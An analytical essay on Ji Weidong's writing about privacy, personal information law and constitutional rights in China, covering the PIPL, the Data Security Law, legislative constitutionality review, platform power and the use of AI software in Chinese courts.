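# Ji Weidong on data, privacy and constitutional rights in the age of AI

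## Ji Weidong and the place of privacy in Chinese constitutional law

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born in 1957) is a Chinese sociologist of law, who studies how legal rules work in society. He teaches at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has written for more than thirty years about constitutional government and fair legal procedure in China. More recently he has turned to data and artificial intelligence (AI), which he believes require rethinking constitutional rights, privacy and the protection of personal information.

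The text of China's current Constitution, adopted in 1982, contains neither a general right to privacy nor a right over personal information, though ordinary statutes now cover both. What a constitutional right would add depends on what the Constitution already protects and on who can enforce it, given that Chinese courts do not strike down statutes.

### Career and earlier books

Ji graduated in law from Peking University in 1983, then took a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University in Japan. He joined Kobe University as an associate professor in 1990, according to Coursera's profile *JI Weidong*, and was a full professor there from 1996 until 2008, when he returned to China as dean of the law school at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He remained dean until 2018. His current posts, according to the university's faculty page *Ji Weidong*, include director of its Center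 for AI Governance and Law, chair of the computational law association of the China Computer Federation and co-chair of the board of the United Nations University's Global AI Network.

His books follow a similar path, from *New Views on Constitutionalism* (2002) and *The Significance of Legal Procedures* (2004) to the volumes he has edited since 2020 on legal change in the AI era and on data ethics. Ji opens the first volume of *Building the Rule of Law in China* (2018), the English edition of his essays, with his work on procedure. In the *Epilogue to the Enlarged Chinese Edition*, he explains that he put it first because of an intuition that procedural justice is the key to China's "institutional innovation".

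Ji explains the reasoning behind that intuition most clearly in the essay *憲政的規範結構* (2003), "The Normative Structure of Constitutionalism". It begins with two pictures of a legal order. One is the pyramid of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in which every rule draws its validity from a higher one, up to a basic norm at the top. The other is the *taiji* diagram, the circle in which yin and yang keep turning into each other. On Ji's account, modern Western states divide power among several institutions and unify their legal norms in one hierarchy, whereas imperial China concentrated power and based public order on three kinds of norm at once (human feeling, reason and law), with no fixed ranking among them. Ji thinks the constitutional reformers in the last years of the Qing never saw this difference clearly, so they argued about who should hold undivided power when they should have argued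 about how power was structured.

In *在啟蒙傳統中的新憲政論*, a review of the constitutional book, Jiang Yuhao (2005) identifies the practical consequence, which was that rulers faced no constraint and the people bargaining below them had no rules. According to Jiang, Ji's remedy is to place neutral and stable procedures between the two. People can still negotiate and hold different values, but officials have much less room for arbitrary decisions.

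In the 2003 essay, Ji draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue that the Western pyramid of law is itself partly circular, and he does not ask China simply to import it. A legal system's own norms determine what counts as law, but those norms also change in response to facts outside the system. He takes from the constitutional scholar Karl Loewenstein the idea that no constitution is final and that constitutional democracies experiment to find better ways of protecting rights. He therefore describes constitutionalism as trial and error in institutional form. His one condition, which he calls "new proceduralism," is that revision must go through fair procedures, so that those who pronounce the law cannot say whatever suits them.

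Ji also argues that citizens need a protected way to dissent, because objections reveal where the system has gone wrong. A good constitution should also leave a "permitted range" for unforeseen developments, with a reviewing body to decide when a disputed practice falls outside it. His examples, private ownership and freedom of contract, come from economic reform. The essay does not discuss data or computers, so any link to his later writing on AI is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because someone who holds that constitutional texts should change as society changes, and that procedure keeps such change legitimate, already has a method for dealing with a new technology.

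### What the Constitution protects

Four articles of the Chinese constitution bear most directly on privacy. Article 33 contains the human rights clause, added in 2004, which says that the state respects and protects human rights. The other three are more concrete, and their wording here follows an older English translation of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2008). Article 38 makes the personal dignity of citizens inviolable and prohibits insult, libel and false accusation. Article 39 protects the home against unlawful search or intrusion. Article 40 protects the freedom and privacy of correspondence, with exceptions only for state security or criminal investigation, under procedures set by law. It prohibits infringement by any "organization or individual", which includes companies as well as officials.

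Article 39 protects the home and Article 40 protects correspondence. A retailer that works out from a customer's purchases that the customer is ill has not entered a home or opened a letter. Article 38, which protects dignity, is broader and might cover the case, but its examples concern attacks on a person's honour. Article 33 is broad enough to cover almost anything, so it settles little by itself.

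A constitutional right over personal information therefore has to come from interpretation, and Chinese scholars have tried several approaches. Zhang Xiang (2022), in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, derives a "bundle" of fundamental rights by reading the correspondence and dignity clauses in light of the human rights clause. Lu Zhenhao (2024), in *作为人权的个人信息权益*, describes dignity as extending from the body (Article 37) to the home, then to correspondence and personal information. Lu also notes that the government's human rights action plan for 2021–2025 lists personal information separately, among civil and political rights. By contrast, Liu Zhiqiang, in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*, accepts that people have statutory rights over their data but finds no basis in the Constitution for a broader category of "digital human rights".

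The label matters because a fundamental right binds the state, including the legislature, and guides how officials and judges should read ordinary law. A legislature can narrow an interest protected only by statute by passing another statute.

### Who can enforce it

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, meets in full once a year, and its much smaller Standing Committee does most of the legislating in between. Under the articles collected in UN Women's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China 1982, as amended to 2018*, both bodies supervise the enforcement of the Constitution. The Standing Committee also interprets the Constitution and may annul regulations of the central government or of local legislatures that conflict with it, but courts have none of these powers.

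In 2003, Ji regarded that arrangement as the central problem. A court interprets a constitution in a concrete case and can adjust its meaning in small steps, whereas a legislature can interpret it only in the abstract, by adding to the text or altering it, which makes interpretation hard to tell apart from amendment. The Constitution then either stays rigid or is amended so often that amendment becomes a careless habit. Ji concluded that courts should have the power to interpret and apply the Constitution in the cases before them, and he called a judicial procedure for reviewing rules against the Constitution the first condition of constitutional government in China.

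That has not happened. Instead, review has grown inside the legislature. "Constitutionality review" was already part of Chinese law in substance, but as Wang Kai (2022) notes in *合宪性审查的百年历程与未来展望*, the concept first appeared by name in the report to the Communist Party's 19th Congress in 2017. The working mechanism is called "recording and review". Bodies that issue regulations and similar documents file them with the Standing Committee, and citizens and organisations can suggest in writing that a particular document be reviewed. The Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's staff body, examines the documents. When it finds a conflict with the Constitution or a statute, it presses the issuing body to revise or repeal the document.

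People use this channel a great deal. In 2025 the Standing Committee received 2,309 documents for filing and 6,705 suggestions for review, according to China Daily's *China to intensify legal review* (2025). The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Work Report* (2026) says its staff examined every suggestion and replied. Much less is published about the results. The Commission's annual report described eleven cases in which a document failed review, and Changhao Wei, in *2025 Recording & Review Report*, calls them carefully selected. According to NPC Observer's *Year in Review*, only two of the published decisions cited the Constitution, and neither relied on it alone. One rejected local rules that required disabled people to have local household registration to register a motorised wheelchair, and the other disapproved a local policy that denied such registration to people with criminal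 records. NPC Observer, a publication that follows the legislature, complains that the report again offered little reasoning.

An earlier case dealt more directly with data. Several provinces had allowed the police to inspect the communication records of motorists involved in accidents, since the records could show whether a driver had been on the phone just before a crash. In 2018 the Commission decided that these provisions involved citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence and were unlawful, according to NPC Observer's *Recording & Review Pt. 5* (2019). An old clause about correspondence thus protected personal data from the police without any amendment to the Constitution. The case is probably the best evidence that the existing articles can be interpreted to cover data privacy.

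But the same case also shows the limits of this form of review. It concerned provincial rules, and the Commission works by persuading the bodies that made such rules to change them. When a body withdraws its own rules, there is no formal ruling on what the Constitution means, so the next complainant has little to build on. National statutes are even harder to challenge. The Standing Committee itself passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, so it would have to judge whether its own law respects the Constitution. Under present arrangements, a constitutional right over personal information would mostly affect lower-ranking rules and how statutes are interpreted, and nobody could use it to have a court set a statute aside.

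### Privacy and personal information

Ordinary law has meanwhile moved quickly. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. The full Congress adopted the Civil Code in 2020, and it came into force on 1 January 2021. The Data Security Law (DSL), which covers data of all kinds, followed on 1 September 2021 and the PIPL on 1 November. *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), the United Nations University's account of a speech by Ji, calls the three data statutes the "pillars" of China's approach.

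The Civil Code covers privacy and personal information in a single chapter. Its title, quoted by Wang Qinghua (2022) in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, joins the "right to privacy" to the "protection of personal information", so only privacy is called a right. The Code defines privacy as a person's undisturbed private life, together with the private spaces, activities and information that the person does not want others to know. Personal information is a much larger category and does not depend on secrecy. It includes a person's name and even a work telephone number printed on their business card. Where the two overlap, as with a medical diagnosis that the patient keeps quiet, the privacy rules apply first, and the rules for personal information apply to anything the privacy rules do not cover.

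The PIPL widened the larger category further. Wang Liming, in *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用*, explains the change as a move from one test to two. Under the Civil Code, the test is whether information can identify someone. Article 4 of the PIPL also covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but excludes anonymised information. The browsing history of a known account holder may never reveal a name, but it counts because it relates to that person. Wang's reason for the wider test is that in an age of big data, much information greatly affects people's lives without pointing to a name, address or telephone number.

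Scholars disagree about whether privacy and data protection rest on the same foundation. Qi Yanping and Li Xu (2021), in *个人数据保护论争中的隐私权*, describe one camp that treats data protection as a branch of privacy and another that wants a separate right. Qi and Li see a difference in kind because, in their view, privacy expresses the ideal of a wholly private sphere, linked to dignity, and data protection has other purposes.

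The distinction matters in practice for data analysis because analysis can turn one category into the other. None of the shopper's individual purchases is a secret, and the shop obtained each record openly, but together the records may reveal a pregnancy or an illness that the shopper has told no one about. Liu Xianquan (2025), in *人工智能时代公民隐私权的刑法保护*, makes this point about generative AI, arguing that large models can process masses of "low-sensitivity" information until it identifies individuals and becomes what Liu calls derived private data. Liu also expects people's control over their privacy to weaken, from knowing and deciding to accepting the default.

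A law that protects only what people keep to themselves would protect the shopper too late, because the shopper had nothing to hide until someone combined the records. A law that covers all personal information can apply from the first purchase, but it must specify what the shop may do with records that are harmless individually. When asked to agree to the collection of these records, the shopper cannot know what they will later reveal.

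## Ji's case for rethinking constitutional rights

The shopper's main disadvantage is a lack of power, because the shop can analyse the purchase records and act on what it finds, while the shopper cannot see or challenge the analysis. Most of Ji's writing on AI deals with such disadvantages. He asks who really makes a decision, whether the person affected can contest it, and who is accountable when it is wrong.

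One of Ji's essays, *数据、隐私以及人工智能时代的宪法创新* ("Data, Privacy and Constitutional Innovation in the Age of AI"), is about constitutional change, but the title alone does not show what new right he proposes, if any, or whether he wants to amend the Constitution. Three other papers set out his reasoning about power and procedure. *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (2020), on AI in the courts, and *人工智能时代的法律议论* (2019), "Legal Argument in the Age of AI", came out before the data laws of 2021. *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2025) is evidence of his current view of states and technology companies, but he may not have held that view before the laws passed.

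### The state, the companies, or both

Ji begins the 2025 paper with the state, as described by Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who called the sovereign state "Leviathan". In Hobbes's scheme, people make a contract with one another to hand their power to a sovereign, who promises them nothing in return. Ji calls this a design for "unlimited government" and considers it very dangerous for individuals. He writes that the twentieth-century revolution in China, his own country, created a "mega-Leviathan" that reached into private life and, for a time, tried to reach into people's minds.

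For restraining such a state, he draws on classical Western models, citing Immanuel Kant on natural rights, the English Bill of Rights of 1689, the French declaration of 1789 and the United States Constitution. He adds that modern Western law arrived in China with unequal treaties and foreigners' exemption from Chinese courts, so many Chinese came to link modernisation with defending national sovereignty. In Ji's view, the wish to protect sovereignty has conflicted with the wish to restrain it ever since, and has often prevailed.

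Online platforms then acquired some of the state's powers. Ji traces this to American laws of the 1990s that shielded platforms from liability for what their users published, and from many copyright claims if they removed infringing copies on request. He compares this protection to the immunity of sovereign states and calls the platforms "quasi-sovereign", like the East India Company. The large Chinese platforms grew under similarly permissive policies. They write rules into their code, rate their users' creditworthiness and impose penalties. Ji sees them as exercising powers that used to belong to government.

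His main example is Sesame Credit, the scoring system linked to Alibaba's payment service Alipay. A person's score could affect their ability to rent a car, book a hotel room or buy insurance. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court signed a cooperation agreement with Sesame Credit. According to Ji, the aim was to use data on people's assets, spending and whereabouts to help courts freeze property during lawsuits and enforce judgments afterwards. He gives no figures for the agreement's use, so the example shows that the two kinds of power can combine, but not how much difference this made.

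Still, it is a good example for his purposes, because a right that binds only the state would leave the company free to collect the data, and a statute that regulates only companies would not restrain the court that uses it. The natural inference, which goes beyond Ji's wording, is that a constitutional right over data would need to include a duty to protect, meaning that the state would have to shield people from private companies as well as from its own officials.

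Ji describes conflict as well as cooperation between the state and the platforms. The Chinese government began to turn against the platforms' market power in 2018 and sharply tightened its control over them in 2020, though it still wants them to grow. The state has its own reasons both to restrain the companies and to cooperate with them, so it is a doubtful protector of the individual.

### A transparent society and an opaque algorithm

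In the 2019 article, Ji comes closest to explaining what AI adds to this imbalance. He describes a fundamental contradiction between the "transparent society" and the "black-box algorithm". An ordinary program follows instructions people have written. In simpler forms of machine learning, people still choose which features of the data the system will measure. A deep-learning system finds those features itself, so it can discover patterns nobody was looking for, but its results are harder to predict, understand, check and control. Ji expects this difficulty to grow as more AI systems connect to one another.

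Ji does not explain what he means by a transparent society. The obvious reading is that data expose people to view while the systems that analyse the data stay closed. On that reading, one can reconstruct why the older privacy rights fall short, although neither of the two earlier papers analyses the right to privacy. People have some chance of noticing when the police search their home or someone opens their letters. When a company infers an illness from their purchases, they may never learn that they have anything to complain about.

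Ji makes a related argument about what he calls the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship, citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Chinese scholar Gao Qiqi. Courts adopt software to remove the judge's personal leanings from a decision. The software draws its questions and models from past cases, and these questions and models limit what the parties can usefully argue and how far the judge can depart from the expected result. But nobody in the courtroom can inspect how the software reached its answer. Ji says that a system meant to make judgment perfectly objective therefore ends in complete subjectivity.

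The last step of Ji's argument goes too far. An opaque program can still be consistent, and outsiders can test it by changing one fact in a case, such as the defendant's home province, and comparing the results. Nobody can run that test on a human judge, who will remember the first version of the case. Opacity therefore makes a program's bias hard to explain but not always hard to detect. Ji's argument is strongest where the operator refuses to allow such tests, but law could fix that lack of access.

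### What happened to the trial

Ji makes this argument in most detail for the courts, in a paper that shares its title with a Chinese one published in early 2018. Gong Xiangrui and Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, had published an article on computerising Chinese law in 1983. In 1993 a team at Wuhan University began building a computer system for criminal law that more than a hundred courts, prosecutors' offices and law firms later used. In 1999 the Supreme People's Court made information technology part of its reform plan. Ji thinks the court hoped that computers would make up for a shortage of money and qualified judges, and would help reduce corruption and inconsistent rulings.

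The boldest experiment was in Shandong province, where by 2006 the Zichuan District Court and other local courts were using software to calculate criminal sentences. Wang Jiandong, the president of the Zichuan court, defended the software on the grounds that many judges in poor rural areas had little professional training and abused their discretion, and that it held them to a common standard. Ji accepts that the problem was real and credits the court with trying to solve it.

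But he also thinks the idea caught on so easily for an older reason. Imperial China's criminal codes were meant to fix the penalty for each offence so exactly that the judge had almost nothing left to decide. In his 1993 essay on legal procedure, Ji remarked that if China's ancestors had had computers, they might have designed automatic sentencing software themselves. He objected that the codes prevented arbitrary decisions by preventing choice altogether, whereas a fair procedure leaves room for choice and disciplines it. He quotes the passage at length in the AI paper, explicitly linking his early work on procedure to his later work on technology.

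Ji objects to computer sentencing on technical grounds. A program can apply a rule to facts and find similar cases, but it has no proper way to decide which of two valid rules should prevail when they conflict. It also leaves out arguments from rights and policy, and the local knowledge that judges pick up but don't write down. Chinese law adds to the difficulty because statutes use words such as "reasonable" without defining them, and local rules often contradict national ones. Laws also keep changing, so one outdated definition in the database can cause errors in many later results.

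These objections apply more to the rule-based programs of 2006 than to current AI. Language models can interpret vague words, weigh competing considerations and explain a proposed answer in ordinary language. They may or may not do this well enough for criminal sentencing, but Ji can no longer argue for caution by claiming that a machine cannot attempt these tasks.

His reply to people who cite the American federal sentencing guidelines has held up better. Ji regards them as closer to a manual on using discretion, and American courts can review them against the Constitution. Chinese courts have no such power over statutes or regulations, and the legislature's recording-and-review procedure examines documents, so it is unclear whether anyone would be responsible for checking that a sentencing program respects constitutional rights.

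### From assistant to co-author

After 2012 the courts became more ambitious in their use of technology. A Shanghai court launched a system with 35 parts, covering everything from remote hearings to the analysis of judgments, and at the end of 2016 Beijing's High Court introduced a program that the press called a "robot judge". In June 2017 a group of experts toured Shanghai, Nanjing and Guiyang to study judicial reforms, but Ji notes that their focus drifted from new institutions to new technology. He accepts tools that search files or prepare records, and he understands why courts wanted them when caseloads were growing at double-digit rates each year, but he worries when the system drafts the judgment.

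Officially, such a draft is only a reference text, which the judge must check and correct. Ji doubts that judges will keep doing this. They have too many cases and face strict legal deadlines, and accepting a draft is easier than rewriting it, so sooner or later they will rely on the drafts. The judge and the company that processes the data will then be deciding the case together. If the result is wrong, the judge can blame the software, and there is very little law on the people who built it.

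This matters so much to Ji because of his account of why judges have power. The law gives judges independence, secure jobs and the final word in a dispute. In return, it selects them strictly, makes them hear cases in public, exposes their reasoning to argument from both sides and usually allows an appeal. An engineer who shapes the judgment shares the judge's power without meeting any of those conditions. I think this is Ji's best argument, because it would apply even to a program that made very few mistakes.

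The safeguards also weaken one another. Debate in court becomes a formality if the draft already contains the answer. An appeal means less if the higher court uses the same system, although Ji mentions appeals only briefly and does not discuss this reason. He is more explicit about how law develops. New rights and rules often emerge because a judge accepts an argument that earlier judges did not consider, and a system trained on earlier judgments will tend to repeat them, including their mistakes. That would be a heavy loss for Ji, who wanted Chinese courts to develop constitutional rights case by case.

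Part of Ji's evidence is a 2015 survey by the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court, in which about 62% of judges said that staff did not enter case information accurately enough, and 43% said that the information collected was poorly targeted. Ji adds that some data were fraudulent because courts wanted to look good in performance assessments. These problems support his warning about training a system on the existing records, but they do not show that judges had begun to copy machine drafts. He cites no case in which a judge did so, and only predicts that "algorithmic dictatorship" will become unavoidable once reliance on AI is common.

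### Two forecasts that do not fit together

Ji opens the paper by declaring that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, is imminent. As evidence he cites a genetically modified fluorescent rabbit in 2000, the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the game, in 2017. The rabbit has no bearing on AI, and nobody can infer from a program's mastery of a board game when machines will surpass people at everything else.

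A later footnote in the same paper conflicts with this prediction. Ji reports a discussion with engineers and lawyers at Microsoft's headquarters in October 2017, where everyone thought that robot judges were impossible in the foreseeable future because a judge has to understand people's minds and the context of their quarrel. It is hard to believe both predictions, since a machine that surpassed human intelligence would presumably understand a quarrel between neighbours. Given how quickly AI has improved since 2017, the one in the footnote now looks more likely to be wrong.

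Ji's argument depends on neither of them. Overworked judges may rely on a mediocre system because it saves time, and they have even more reason to rely on an excellent one. Ji would still have an objection if AI became better than judges at reaching correct results. Near the end of the paper, he argues that persuasion rather than force defines the rule of law. The losing side needs to have put its case to someone who had to listen and give reasons. That will not be enough for people who care only about accurate and equal results, particularly if they live in a district where the human judges are corrupt.

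### Procedure as the remedy, and its limits

In the 2019 article, Ji explains what he means by a fair procedure. He adopts eight requirements for good law from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, including that laws be public, clear and consistent, and that the government obey them. Ji sees one basic value behind all eight, the exclusion of arbitrary decisions by those who make, enforce or apply the law. His test for fairness includes neutrality, which means hearing both sides and letting nobody judge their own case. He also asks whether another decision-maker would reach the same result and whether similar people receive similar treatment.

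He then distinguishes legal interpretation from legal argument. Interpreters work out what a rule means and tend to assume that the law already contains an answer. In argument, the parties can question anything, and a claim is justified when no reasoned objection to it remains. Following the Japanese legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue, Ji adds that objectors must give reasons and that both sides may appeal to beliefs they share. He wants designers of court software to leave room for this exchange, and legal experts to supervise what the system learns.

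Yet Ji is much less hostile to computation than phrases such as "algorithmic dictatorship" suggest. He proposes mapping legal principles as a network so that software can estimate how much weight each deserves. His worked example has six principles and a matrix *R*, with a 1 wherever two principles are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *R* by a column of ones counts each principle's links, giving scores of 1, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 2. Multiplying *R* by those scores replaces each principle's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, giving 4, 4, 8, 9, 9 and 6. The software repeats this step until the proportions between the scores settle, so a link to an important principle counts for more than a link to a minor one.

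Ji's table puts the third principle at 0.89, behind the fourth and fifth at 1.00. The 0.89 appears to be a slip, because it is the ratio after the second multiplication (8 to 9), and completing the calculation gives 1.00 for all three.

The slip is harmless, but the method has a more serious problem. A newly recognised right has few links to established principles, so it would score low because it is new. Ji also suggests counting how often principles appear in judgments, the press and online discussion. That would favour popular claims, while one purpose of a constitutional right is to protect people whose claims are unpopular. A right over personal information would have scored badly in the years when people most needed someone to argue for it. The method would therefore tend to entrench past decisions, a danger Ji warns about, and the only safeguard is the human supervisors.

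The legal changes he asks for are modest by comparison. When Ji wrote the courts paper, legislators were revising the laws on judges and court organisation, and he urged them to define who takes part in deciding a case. He wanted the new rules to cover judicial assistants, data departments, engineers and outside contractors, and to protect the judge's freedom to weigh the evidence. These are all changes to ordinary statutes, and neither of the two earlier papers proposes a new constitutional right or an amendment to the Constitution. In the 2025 paper, Ji looks beyond domestic law to global agreements on digital technology backed by "legal and technical due process", meaning that fair procedure should govern the technology as well as the law.

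Extending this remedy from courts to companies would be difficult. A court already has hearings, reasons and appeals, and Ji wants to preserve them. A shop or a credit-scoring company has none of these, so the law would have to create them, determine which decisions are serious enough to need them and find someone to enforce them. These protections could help someone shut out of a hotel by a low credit score, since there is a decision to challenge. They would do less for the shopper whose illness the shop has worked out, because the shop may never refuse that person anything and the harm may simply be that it knows about the illness.

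## What the two data laws of 2021 adopted, and what Ji has said since

The PIPL creates some of the procedures that companies lacked. Legislative staff began work on it in 2018, and it went through three readings. The Standing Committee's gazette for 2021 prints the law and the committee reports on each draft. The reports mention suggestions from experts without naming the experts, so they don't show that Ji influenced the law where it matches his proposals.

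Before the law passed, Ji had argued that people should be able to contest a decision before someone neutral, hear the reasons for it and know who took part in making it. He had also begun to worry about surveillance. In *疫情監控* (2020), a comparison of epidemic controls, he describes governments that measure bodies, predict motives and track daily routines, and calls this a severe challenge to a system of rights built on privacy and individual freedom.

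### The reference to the Constitution

According to Article 1 of the PIPL, the legislature made the law "pursuant to the Constitution". The second draft still lacked these words. In August 2021 the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reported that some Standing Committee members, experts and members of the public wanted to add them. The committee agreed and explained why in one short paragraph, citing the constitutional provisions on human rights, personal dignity and correspondence.

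The phrase gives nobody a new legal claim, but it encourages judges to read vague provisions of the PIPL in favour of dignity. Ji had wanted courts to interpret the Constitution itself, which they still cannot do, so Article 1 meets only a small part of his demand. Scholars disagree about how much the phrase means, partly because, as Zhang Xiang notes, the drafting materials do not fully explain it. It can also introduce quite different aims, as in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), a draft by Chinese scholars translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. That draft opens with the same formula and then lists promoting AI innovation as its first purpose.

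### Consent and its exceptions

The PIPL places most of its duties on the "processor", the organisation or person that decides why and how to use the information. Article 13 gives processors seven legal grounds for using it, the first of which is consent. The other six, which do not require consent, cover contracts and staff management, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting, information that is already public, and anything else that a statute or administrative regulation allows.

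A shop can therefore keep the record of an order without asking, because it needs the record to deliver the goods. It does not need to work out whether the customer is ill, so in practice it would need consent to do that. Health information is also sensitive under Article 28, so the shop needs separate consent and a sufficient necessity. Article 28 defines sensitive information by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause, not by where the information came from, so the natural reading is that it covers illnesses the shop infers as well as those the customer discloses. In principle, this solves much of the problem of records that are harmless individually, but the customer still has to find out about the inference.

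Ji was asking for something other than consent. Article 16 of the Personal Information Protection Law bars companies from refusing service to people who withhold consent, unless the service needs the information. That removes the crudest form of pressure, but people who agree still have no say in how the analysis works.

### Decisions made by software

Article 24, on automated decision-making, comes closest to Ji's idea of fair procedure. A processor that uses a program to assess people and make decisions about them must keep the decisions transparent and the results fair. It may not set unreasonably different prices for different people. Legislators added this pricing rule in August 2021 after calls to stop companies from using data to overcharge regular customers. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and can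 refuse to let a program alone decide. A traveller who loses a hotel room because of a credit score could use both rights if losing the room counts as a "major effect", a term the law does not define.

The word "alone" weakens this protection considerably. Ji's overworked judge, who signs a machine's draft without properly checking it, is formally a human decision-maker, so the defendant could not use the right to refuse. Nor could a customer whose loan application a bank clerk rejects on a program's advice. The processor also explains its own decision, whereas under Ji's test for fairness, nobody may judge their own case. Under Article 50, people can sue when a processor rejects their request, but they reach a neutral listener only by going to court.

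Ji also wanted the law to identify the engineers and contractors behind a decision. Article 55 requires an impact assessment before a processor uses automated decision-making, and Article 21 requires the processor to supervise any contractor that handles the information. Both duties could later help establish who was responsible. But the processor writes its own assessment, need only keep it for three years, and does not have to publish it or show it to the people affected. Article 24 and these duties partly meet Ji's demand.

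The law gives individuals several other rights, which Wang Qinghua describes as a bundle of public-law rights. People can see and copy their information, correct it, have it deleted in certain cases and move it to another processor under conditions the internet regulator sets. If they suffer damage, the processor must prove it was not at fault. That rule helps with the imbalance Ji describes, because the company holds most of the evidence.

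### Public bodies and large platforms

Articles 33 to 37 extend the PIPL to state bodies, which may not collect more than their legal duties require and must follow the procedures set by laws and administrative regulations. They must also notify people, unless secrecy rules apply or notice would interfere with their work. Article 45 removes the right to see and copy one's information in the same cases, so someone whom an agency has lawfully not notified cannot find out by asking.

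Enforcement is also weaker against state bodies. A company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations. When a state body breaks the rules, its superior or a data regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the officials responsible face disciplinary measures. Ji wanted real constraints on the state, and this system only partly provides them because one part of the government supervises another.

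The law also would not necessarily stop the cooperation between the courts and Sesame Credit that Ji describes. A company normally needs separate consent before it passes personal information to another processor, but Article 13 makes an exception for processing that a legal duty requires. If a statute entitles a court to demand someone's payment and travel records, the company can hand them over without that person's consent. There are good reasons to let courts find a debtor's hidden assets, but the power Ji worries about comes from joining the two sets of records.

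Article 58 also requires the largest platforms to set up a compliance system and an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, write fair and open platform rules, and publish regular reports. Legislators were treating platforms as rule-makers, much as Ji does when he calls them "quasi-sovereign". The article partly meets Ji's demand for accountability, but it also adds to the private power that prompted his demand, because it requires platforms to cut off merchants and apps that seriously violate the law. It provides no hearing for a business that loses access, and the law doesn't specify who appoints the outside supervisors.

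### The Data Security Law and the trade in data

Qian Ziyu (2021), in *论数据财产权的构建*, contrasts the DSL's national security perspective with that of the PIPL, which starts from personality rights, the civil-law rights that protect a person's dignity and identity. Article 1 of the DSL lists protecting individuals and organisations among the law's aims, alongside data security, economic use and national sovereignty, but does not mention the Constitution.

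Article 21 grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm a leak, alteration or misuse could cause. The authorities list "important data" and give the strictest protection to "core data", which bears on national security and the most vital parts of the economy. A national map of gas pipelines would rank far above one shopper's receipts. This grading is sensible for security, but it does not address Ji's question of whether the shopper can challenge what others do with the receipts.

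Article 38 of the DSL requires state bodies to collect data within their legal duties and keep personal information confidential. Article 35 lets the police and state security agencies obtain data for national security or criminal investigation after a strict approval procedure, and data holders must cooperate. The procedure does not include a hearing for the person concerned. These provisions partly meet Ji's demand for restraint on officials, but they offer very little of the procedural protection he had in mind.

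Neither law settles who owns the economic value of data. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's central government, addressed that question in the Data Twenty Articles of December 2022. The document separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. According to the article *数据知识产权登记制度构建*, it also encourages new ways of registering property in data. But it is a policy document, and legislation has progressed slowly. Zhang Anyi (2026) writes in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* that disagreement among scholars and courts has prevented a breakthrough in legislation on companies' data rights.

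The effect of such a property right on individuals depends on its design. In Qian's version, a person's existing rights limit what the owner of a dataset can do, but the owner gains power when the person waives those rights. A routine click on "agree" would then expand the company's property right as well as allow it to process the data. In his 2025 paper, Ji notes the dispute over whether the value of data is fairly distributed, but he does not propose a formula for sharing it.

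### Facial recognition at the gate

Guo Bing, a legal scholar in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a safari park in 2019. The park admitted pass-holders by fingerprint, then switched to facial recognition and told them they could not enter normally without registering their faces. Guo sued. In November 2020 a district court awarded him about 1,000 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints as well. The courts treated the dispute mainly as a contract and consumer protection case. They refused to declare the park's facial recognition rules invalid, so the judgment did not directly help other visitors.

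A visitor today has a stronger case. Under Articles 28 to 30 of the PIPL, the park needs a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and the visitor's separate consent before it can process facial data, and it must explain why it needs the data and how the processing affects the visitor. Rules issued by the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, in force since 1 June 2025, prohibit facial recognition as the only means of verification when another method can achieve the same purpose, so the visitor can demand a card or ticket check instead. Visitors who have already registered can withdraw their consent and demand deletion, then sue if the park refuses.

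Residents of a housing compound can make the same demands of the property manager. The Supreme People's Court had already issued an interpretation in 2021 under which courts should support residents who refuse facial recognition and ask for another reasonable way to enter.

People who don't want to sue can complain to a data regulator, which must tell them the outcome. Prosecutors and consumer organisations can also sue when a company violates many people's rights. There is some evidence that the authorities enforce the duty to assess risks beforehand. Zhong Yiming reports in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that in September 2025 the police found that a supplier of AI training data was processing facial data without the required assessment, and penalised it.

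A constitutional claim would add nothing against the safari park, because the visitor can already get another way to enter, deletion of the data and compensation through ordinary law. Such a claim might matter if the police ran the camera under a local regulation, because they could rely on their legal duties instead of consent. Residents could then ask the Standing Committee's staff to review the regulation, as happened with the rules on motorists' phone records.

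### Ji's later views

In his 2025 paper, Ji never mentions the PIPL or the DSL. He says China has responded to the new digital powers with antitrust measures against platforms, state support for AI models and strict control of blockchains, the shared ledgers that let people deal with one another without a central intermediary. He leaves out individual data rights. Perhaps he thinks they have made little difference, or he may only have been interested in sovereignty.

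In that paper he still calls privacy the basis of all freedoms. He also explains the "transparent society" of his 2019 article more fully, as one in which sensors constantly monitor people. His example is the epidemic, when officials assigned people red health codes that "electronically shackled" them. After November 2021, Article 24 of the PIPL should in principle have entitled someone with a wrong red code to an explanation, at least if a program had assigned it. Ji does not make this connection, though such a case would have been a good test of whether the new procedures worked under pressure.

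For a time Ji seems to hope that blockchain could let individuals take back control of their information. But he also describes China's "sovereign blockchain", which builds government supervision into the ledger, so the state has largely closed off that option in China. His remaining answer is "technical due process", which would set rules on who writes the code, who controls those people, how they justify the code beforehand and correct it afterwards, and what limits apply to surveillance. The PIPL covers parts of this with its assessments and camera rules, but it has little on who controls the programmers.

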